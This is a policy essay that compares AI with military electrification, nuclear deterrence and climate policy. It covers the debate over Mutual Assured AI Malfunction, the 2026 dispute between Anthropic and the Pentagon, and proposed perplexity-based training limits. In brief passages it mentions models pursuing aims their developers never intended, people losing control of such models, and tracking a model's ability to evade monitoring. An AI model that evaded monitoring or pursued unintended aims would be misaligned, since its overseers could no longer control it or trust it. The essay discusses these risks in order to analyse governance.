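Russia might simply have been poorer or worse organised than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, a narrow technology of the same period. Russia came closer to keeping up in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, the best of which matched foreign designs. The comparison is only suggestive, because Russian submarines depended on German engines and so suffered from the same industrial weakness. Ding and Dafoe accept that one historical case is a limited basis for generalising.

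Ding and Dafoe draw three lessons for AI. First, scholars and officials pay too much attention to autonomous weapons, when AI's effects on communications, intelligence and logistics will matter more overall. Second, they expect a broad supply of ordinary AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers. Buying dynamos was not enough to electrify an army, so they dispute the suggestion by Horowitz and other scholars that commercial AI may spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Third, if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the early 2010s, its largest military effects could take until around the 2050s.

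Ding and Dafoe distinguish improvement in a technology from its adoption by armies, so AI's fast progress since 2021 does not refute that estimate. That progress does make the dates of electrification a weak guide to AI's timing, and Ding and Dafoe allow that adoption in general may be speeding up. A gradual transformation can also include single applications that have a large effect immediately. In their own history, British codebreakers read a German diplomatic telegram in 1917 that helped to bring the United States into the war, long before armed forces had finished electrifying. Hacking is a plausible candidate for such an application of AI.

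### From mutual destruction to mutual sabotage

Cold War deterrence depended on each superpower expecting that, if it struck first, some of its rival's nuclear weapons would survive, and the rival would detect the attack, know who had launched it, and destroy the attacker's cities. According to Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, neither superpower attacked because it could expect to be destroyed in a second strike. This is called mutual assured destruction. It fails if the first strike can destroy all the victim's weapons, or if the victim does not notice the attack in time or cannot tell who launched it.

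*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an AI counterpart to nuclear mutual assured destruction, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert interference to open attack. If every major power expects this, none has much reason to try. For this to work, the powers would have to see how far each other's projects had got, share some understanding of which step would provoke sabotage, and believe that their rivals had both the means and the will to carry it out. Hendrycks has suggested that the step should be "intelligence recursion", meaning a large fleet of AI systems that do AI research with no people involved.

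| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What a state must detect | Missiles or explosions, and who launched them | The progress of a rival's research |
| What must survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The ability to sabotage |
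| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |

The similarity between the names MAIM and MAD is therefore misleading, and MAIM's defenders partly agree. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and the known attacker on which nuclear deterrence depends. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it needs neither. They argue that a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not anyone could trace it, and that a rival acts on the danger it sees without waiting to be attacked. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

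That answers the objection, but it means the long peace between the superpowers offers little support, because that peace is evidence about threats of retaliation that nobody carried out, not about policies of attacking first. Attacking first can also reduce what outsiders know about a programme, as it did in Iran, where inspections stopped after the strikes.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that the proposal also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet insecure enough for rival states to follow each other's progress and interfere with it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race but warns that if projects became hard to sabotage covertly, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

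Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a rival. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, David Abecassis argues that sabotage probably delays a project without ending it, because developers can restore an earlier version of a model and carry on. He considers delay a weak threat against a state that hopes to dominate the world. In the war games he had seen, a small sample, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped them. A stronger threat would have to extend to targets outside AI, which would raise the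 risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing despite the threat. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, it might choose less dangerous research methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These effects are real but more modest than nuclear deterrence, where success meant that no attack came.

### The difficulty of seeing progress

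The most damaging criticism is that superintelligence may be hard to observe. After the first Soviet test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. People may recognise it only gradually, and perhaps some time after it exists.

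Jason Ross Arnold develops the objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to follow, and may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying could also raise tensions, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the method too.

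Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead, and recommend sabotage. They might also miss a new model design until it was too late to respond. Arnold fears that the risk of missing such an advance makes mistaken sabotage more likely. If failing to act could mean permanent subjugation, an uncertain government may prefer to attack, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack sooner. Crisis channels between Washington and Beijing could clear up some false alarms if each side believed the other.

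Setting the red line earlier or later does not remove the difficulty. Abecassis notes that research is already being automated step by step, so a state could approach full automation without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. The final stage might also be over before anyone could react. The proposal relies on inspections, which states would obtain by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when its threat applied. Abecassis would rather draw the line at chip manufacture or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor, but such a line would also stop much AI that threatens nobody.

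Hendrycks and Khoja have three replies. First, they say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Second, they say that in most projections recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it, and that the work would need data centres too large and hot to hide easily. Third, they deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

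The reply about ambiguity is the most persuasive, but the comparison holds only in part. A country whose power grid has failed knows that something has happened, even if it has not said in advance how it would respond, while a country watching a rival's research may not know. Any estimate of when a recursion will occur is a forecast that nobody can check against experience. Poor visibility is a problem in races generally, but MAIM relies on good visibility more than some alternatives do.

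One such alternative is to make a rival's lead less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take this approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, they recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. Michael Mazarr likewise proposes mutual restraint and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A resilient country can withstand misjudging a rival's progress for a while, but resilience would help little if a single breakthrough could settle the contest.

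### When superintelligence would create a threshold

The case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) rests on the possibility that one state could gain a "strategic monopoly". Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could do so by inventing new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. If that happened, the gradual history of electricity would be a poor guide, and the first superintelligence would change a state's position more sharply than the first atomic bomb did.

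AI research would first have to speed itself up enough to turn a small lead into a large one. A simple model, invented here for illustration, makes the condition precise. Let *A* be a country's AI capability, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that

d*A*/d*t* = *rA*^(1+*b*)

where *r* is a positive constant and *b* measures whether better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. If *b* is zero, growth is exponential, and a country six months behind the leader stays behind by the same ratio. If *b* is negative, that ratio shrinks towards one. If *b* is positive, growth keeps accelerating until the formula gives an infinite value at a definite date. With *b* = 1, a leader six months ahead is twice as capable as its follower six months before that date, seven times as capable one month before, and about 27 times as capable one week before.

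No real capability becomes infinite, and shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results would slow the process at some point. A threshold would appear only if the gap became enormous before those shortages took effect. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either power could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. In this model, the size of today's gap matters little by itself, since a lead of months is enough to become decisive if *b* is well above zero and fairly harmless if it is not. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, but we can't infer the value of *b* from those plans.

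The leader would then have to turn its ideas into working weapons before rivals caught up or attacked. Fearon stresses that this requires factories, production methods, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Superintelligence might speed this up, but machines would still take time to build and test. The leader would also have to stay in control of its own system and keep anyone from stealing the weights, because a rival with a copy would end its monopoly.

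Against a nuclear power, the new weapons would have to eliminate its ability to retaliate, either by destroying its arsenal in one strike or by stopping nearly every warhead. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time, with no chance of a full rehearsal. A defence would have to work against many decoys and warheads not delivered by missile. Rehman adds that better sensors could expose submarines, but that AI would also help the side hiding them by producing decoys and false signals.

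These arguments show that an attacker could hardly be confident of success, but some leaders might attack without that confidence. Fearon also accepts that a cyberattack might temporarily disable a nuclear force. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI as well as on what it can do. A government that wrongly believes its rival could attack without facing retaliation may still strike first.

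Most countries have no nuclear arsenal that an attacker would have to defeat. Fearon grants that the first state to exploit advanced AI on the battlefield might seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh, or marginal territory from a nuclear one. A sudden lead in AI could therefore be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, even if it barely changed the balance between the United States and China.

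## State ownership of the bomb and private ownership of AI

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, each government owned the weapons and could comply by giving orders to its own armed forces. The leading AI developers in the United States are privately owned. To comply with an AI treaty, the US government would have to rely on companies that raise their own money, sell to the public and sometimes refuse its terms, as Anthropic did in 2026.

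### How the American state came to own nuclear technology

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Congress paid for it, mostly without knowing what the money was for. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today. Private companies did much of the work, but as contractors on government sites. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington State that made the plutonium, and Union Carbide operated one of the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. DuPont did not want a reputation for profiting from war, so it charged its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

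The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made this wartime arrangement permanent. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all the fissile material in the country and every plant that could make it in quantity. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making fissile material or weapons. The act also restricted information about weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. This information was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person was a scientist with no government contract, and it stayed secret until the commission released it. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

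Control of information was the weaker half of the system. The act cut off Britain's access to American nuclear information, even though British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952.

In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act so that private companies could own and run reactors under licence. The government owned the fuel and leased it to them until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership of fuel too. Power companies also feared ruin if a reactor had a serious accident, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money for damages. The state thus moved from owning the technology for nuclear electricity to licensing and partly insuring it, but kept ownership of the warheads.

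### Who pays for AI, and what follows from that

Governments paid for much of the early academic research on AI, but private investors pay for frontier models. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it had raised $30 billion in a single round, not far short of the cost of the Manhattan Project at today's prices. Later that month OpenAI announced $110 billion in investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and said that about 900 million people used ChatGPT each week.

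The US government is a minor customer by comparison. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At most, that is $100 million a year, under 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual sales rate of $14 billion by February.

A company that pays for its own research has to sell the result widely, because most of the cost comes before the first sale. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, a developer spends $10 billion on a model and each subscriber brings in $120 a year more than they cost to serve. The company needs about 83 million subscribers to recover its money in one year. Over three years it would need only 28 million, but a newer model will probably have overtaken this one by then. If a rule excluded a quarter of the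 83 million, the company would have to earn $160 from each of the rest to recover its money in a year. If the government wanted only a thousand vetted organisations to have the model, each would have to contribute $10 million, or the government would have to pay.

The Atomic Energy Commission had no sales to lose, so it could keep secrets and limit its users to a short list without losing revenue. An AI developer, by contrast, loses income with every restriction on who may buy, and can expect rivals to pick up the customers it turns away.

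Unlike a firm that sells only warheads, an AI developer with millions of other customers can afford to turn down a military contract. But the government can still put pressure on the cloud providers, chip suppliers and business customers that the developer depends on.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Bloomberg at Davos that the sales would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Within weeks, others were using the comparison against Anthropic.

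American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance with those terms in place. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

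Anthropic had different reasons for each refusal. It thought Claude was too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no person involved, though it did not rule out such weapons in the future and offered to help with research on them. Its objection to surveillance was mainly about the law. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Anthropic argued that AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

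On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated the company as a danger to national security but its product as essential.

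Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. That ban was potentially much more serious than losing the Pentagon's business, because Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have military contracts. The same evening, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

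Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave the official reasons in a memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would need to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction.

The Pentagon acted under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which have reached opposite conclusions. In March, Judge Rita Lin (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. In August the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic could not see, alter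 or shut down Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, so the company had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions.

The other designation rests on a 2018 law under which companies take their challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). In April that court declined to suspend the designation. In a post reported by the radio station WFMD, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called this a victory for military readiness and said that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief, not a technology company. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and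 causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). By 20 November, the court had not said whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,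 Morse (2026) expected it to do so because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI by June as replacements for Anthropic's Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was set to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

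### Thompson's argument from the private bomb

The technology analyst Ben Thompson took Amodei's comparison literally in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Nuclear weapons limit even the United States, which could bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI will confer power on that scale, Thompson argues, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the American military. The government would have every incentive to destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the armed forces. He concludes that Anthropic can either leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson grants that current models are nowhere near this powerful, but his argument is about how powerful Amodei says they will become.

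Noah Smith reaches the same conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state needs a monopoly on force to make laws and protect people, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs.

The argument assumes that the company would hold the decisive power. A company with a nuclear bomb could destroy a city whatever its customers did. Anthropic only refused to let one customer use its product for two purposes, and it had no technical means of enforcing the refusal. States routinely tolerate suppliers who turn down work, and the case for crushing a private army doesn't apply to them. It would apply to a developer that kept a far more powerful system on its own servers and could use it against the state.

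Amodei's remark also supports less than Thompson concludes from it. Siegler points out in *AI Am Become Death* that Amodei was comparing chips, not AI itself, to nuclear weapons. Amodei's argument was about exports to an adversary. The United States also restricts exports of jet engines and night-vision equipment, but still lets private companies make them.

Podcast host Robert Wiblin objects that Thompson slides from predicting what a powerful government will do to accepting it. He adds that a government that really feared private nuclear powers would act on the whole industry and propose legislation, instead of singling out one company and signing up its rival. American nuclear history supports him, since the 1946 act applied to everyone and went through Congress. The Pentagon's conduct also supports him. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael wrote to Amodei that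 the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

This makes Thompson's theory a poor explanation of what happened in February, but it could still be right about the future. Nuclear history can't settle the matter, because the United States never had to deal with a private company that had nuclear weapons. The government paid for the bomb and owned the plutonium from the start. With AI, it would have to take control of something that companies had already built and sold to much of the economy.

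### Patel's replies: industrialisation and rival suppliers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) partly agrees with this in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He writes that if he were defence secretary, he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms, because a military can't let a supplier cut off technology it relies on. He also accepts that no government would let the only company able to build nuclear weapons decide how to use them. But he objects to punishing Anthropic, and he rejects the nuclear comparison for two reasons.

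Patel argues that AI is closer to industrialisation than to a bomb. Industrialisation also produced weapons, including aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually nuclear weapons. Free societies responded by restricting particular weapons and uses, and did not give the state the right to requisition any factory it liked. Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses, such as mass surveillance.

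This reply assumes that the law can separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones, and can act in time. Both are harder for AI than for a chemical weapon, which needs a plant and ingredients that inspectors can look for. The same AI agent can find a software flaw for the program's owner or for a thief. Smith imagines an angry teenager who gets an agent to design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. If one such misuse could kill millions of people, a government could not rely on punishing the culprit afterwards and would want to control who had the capability. That would bring AI policy closer to the nuclear model, even though AI has thousands of harmless uses.

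Industrial history also includes more coercion than Patel allows. In 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars so the factories could make weapons. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, dates from the Korean War and lets the government put its own orders ahead of a manufacturer's other orders. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. On this precedent, the government can compel a private manufacturer in an emergency only if a law authorizes it.

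Patel's other reason is that rival suppliers exist. A government can hardly claim that it must override one company's rights to get a vital capability when it could sign a voluntary contract with any of half a dozen competitors. Events have mostly supported this argument. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the Pentagon found replacements within months.

They were not perfect substitutes, though. The government gave itself six months to switch, and in April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company had withheld from general release. Patel also concedes that the reply fails, and private control becomes unacceptable, if one company ever gains an insurmountable lead. He expects many competitive companies instead, so he and Thompson disagree largely about how far ahead the leading company will get.

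Even if that forecast is right, competition ensures that the military has a supplier but does not stop the suppliers from becoming too powerful. A state that would not tolerate one company with nuclear weapons has no obvious reason to tolerate several. Smith thinks several companies with a superintelligence each would be like warlords, with every government subordinate to them.

Rival suppliers also make a company's refusal less effective. Patel admires Anthropic's stand, but expects that within about a year of any refusal, another vendor or an open-weight model could do the surveillance. He therefore looks to legislation for lasting protection. Thompson also wants new laws on surveillance, so the two agree more about the remedy than about the nuclear comparison.

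### The negotiated line between peaceful and military use

The nuclear rules that people now want to copy for AI cover all nuclear technology, including reactors that private companies run for profit. Patel says that a nuclear bomb does one thing, and Siegler sets nuclear power aside as irrelevant. That is fair as a description of the bomb, but it leaves out much of what the rules cover.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, rather than finding it in the technology itself. Most proliferation crises have been disputes about where that line lies. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to the IAEA, was partly an offer to share civilian technology while limiting the spread of weapons. It was also an attempt to make nuclear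 development respectable despite its risks and to draw attention away from its military side. Röhrlich adds that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof.

For a time, some governments considered certain nuclear explosions peaceful. Between 1961 and 1973 the United States set off 27 of them to test whether they could dig harbours and canals or release natural gas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises members without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of such explosions. Other governments became much more suspicious of the idea after India's supposedly peaceful test in 1974. The test-ban treaty of 1996, which has never come into force, would ban all nuclear explosions.

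The lack of a natural line between civilian and military AI therefore weakens the nuclear analogy less than it seems to. The more important difference is that, once negotiators agree on a line, compliance is harder to measure for AI. An inspector can test whether uranium is enriched above 20 per cent, but nobody can test a model for "mass surveillance" in the same way. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, made a similar point from the other side in a post that Thompson quotes. He argued that banning autonomous weapons with an exception for defence immediately raises the question of what is autonomous and what is defensive, and concluded that elected leaders should answer such questions.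 For Claude, the answers were in a supply contract, and the Pentagon could avoid them by buying from another company.

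## Greenhouse gas emissions and AI risk as problems of collective action

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about which uses of AI to forbid. Climate negotiators can mostly avoid that question, because carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a hospital or an arms factory. Their difficulty is that each country gets the energy but bears only a small part of the damage, so it wants the others to cut first. AI companies often describe their own position similarly. A developer in a race has different incentives from a small emitter, however, and nobody has yet found a unit for measuring AI harm.

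### Why a tonne of carbon dioxide can have one price

Carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product of producing heat or power. It is a stock pollutant, meaning that the harm depends more on the accumulated total than on this year's emissions. Winds mix the gas through the atmosphere within a year or two, so it doesn't matter where it is emitted, and much of it stays there for centuries. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that every trillion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C. People now emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds a little under 0.02°C.

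Most of the damage from any one emitter falls on other people, which makes it an externality. Because each tonne emitted does the same damage, a government can correct for this by charging the same price for every tonne. Suppose the price is $30, and a power company can avoid a tonne for $20 while a cement works would have to spend $50. The power company makes the cut and the cement works pays the charge, so the cut happens where it costs least, without the government needing to know either company's costs. Measuring emissions in tonnes also lets countries compare their promises and add them up.

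The unit for measuring emissions is partly a convention when it covers gases other than carbon dioxide. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down in about a decade, so officials count a tonne of it as nearly 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, but more than 80 over twenty years.

Being able to measure emissions in tonnes doesn't make a carbon price popular. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from about 2023, points out that carbon prices have proved hard to enact and often have large loopholes. Most progress has come from a mix of subsidies, efficiency standards and research grants. Governments still need that measurement to tell whether these policies are working.

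### The several routes to AI harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks by cause. People may misuse a model, for instance to write malware. A model may pursue aims its developer never intended, and people could lose control of it as a result. Harm may also come from the combined effect of many people and institutions using AI, as when synthetic text and video make it hard to know what to believe. Accidents can make any of these worse. The categories overlap, and the paper cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which fit no single category.

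No single quantity underlies these harms. Copies of the same model may do no harm in one office and a great deal in another, depending on who uses them and what they can access. Compute is easy to count, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. In 2026 an article in the environmental-policy magazine Resources suggested a "token tax" on the fragments of text that models read and write, with some of the revenue going into a permanent public fund. Such a tax might raise money, but it would price harm poorly, because a model can write a recipe and a password-stealing program in the same number of tokens.

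Courts can deter AI harm by making developers pay damages afterward. This works well for injuries that a victim can trace to a particular system and that the developer can afford to compensate. Liability deters much less when the damage would exceed everything the developer owns, or when thousands of systems have each contributed a little.

### Perplexity as a candidate unit

In late 2026 the leading American developers began to discuss a common measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, then over a text of *N* tokens

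log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and a lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token an even chance would score 0.69. Developers take the measurement after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model practises tasks and learns from rewards.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, the LessWrong contributor Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not pass until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

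Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, proposing that limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show adequate protections before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

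Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as the basis for a limit: better training methods would not loosen the limit, because perplexity measures the result of training. Tenobrus of the evaluation group METR makes a similar point in a comment quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called perplexity an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out with figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that perplexity misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined index of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted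 text better than o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could evade a limit very easily by changing their training so that the score gets worse while the model stays as strong. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater danger that models will pick up aims nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's further worry that developers held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. Climate policy has a similar problem when a rule covers only part of the damage. A charge on carbon dioxide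 alone would encourage power companies to replace coal with gas, whose wells and pipelines leak methane.

The scores aren't comparable between companies either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −875 for each. A company that splits the passage into 1,250 tokens reports 0.70, and one that splits it into 1,750 reports 0.50. Dividing by the number of letters instead would remove that difference. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company also tests on its own texts. An outside body could keep a secret set of texts and test every model on it, if the companies allowed it.

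Engineers could solve most of these measurement problems, but perplexity would still not work like a tonne of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists can add up tonnes from different sources and know roughly how much warming each one causes. Adding together two models' scores of 0.70 is meaningless, and a regulator can't tell from a score who will use a model. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A perplexity limit would be closer to the 20 per cent enrichment threshold for uranium, which marks material that needs stricter control. Such a limit could be useful, but it gives no basis for a price or for trading.

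Kaplan would track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already made a related proposal in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Several measures give a regulator a fuller picture, but an agreement would need a limit for each, and the parties would have to decide whether a good result on one could make up for a bad result on another.

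### A small emitter and a developer in a race

Two hypothetical games show how the incentives differ. In the first, 100 equal countries can each pay 10 for a cut in emissions that is worth 100 to the world, or 1 to each country. A country that makes the cut spends 10 to gain 1, so it ends up 9 worse off than if it hadn't, however many others act. So no country makes the cut, although each would be 90 better off if all of them did.

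Learning that climate damage will be worse than expected hardly changes this. If the damage is five times as great, a country acting alone still gives up 10 to gain 5. No country would act alone unless the damage were more than ten times as great.

Other changes work better. If eleven countries agree to act only together, each gains 11 at a cost of 10, though the 89 outsiders also gain 11 without making the cut. A trade penalty of more than 9 on countries that refuse would give them a reason to join. Cheaper technology removes the problem once the cut costs less than 1. This has happened in part of the real economy. According to Second Thoughts, solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as when the post appeared, by which time solar power had become cheaper than coal.

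In the second game, two AI developers compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance and expects 50. A developer that hurries against a careful rival wins 80 per cent of the time, and two that hurry are even again. Each developer that hurries also adds a 10 per cent chance of an accident that costs both of them *L*. The first developer can expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
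|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 50 | 20 − 0.1*L* |
| First developer hurries | 80 − 0.1*L* | 50 − 0.2*L* |

A developer facing a careful rival does better by hurrying if 80 − 0.1*L* is more than 50. A developer facing a rival that hurries does better by hurrying if 50 − 0.2*L* is more than 20 − 0.1*L*. Both conditions hold when the loss, *L*, is below 300. If both developers put the loss at 200, both hurry and each expects 10, when they could have had 50 each by taking care. If both put it at 400, both take care without a treaty.

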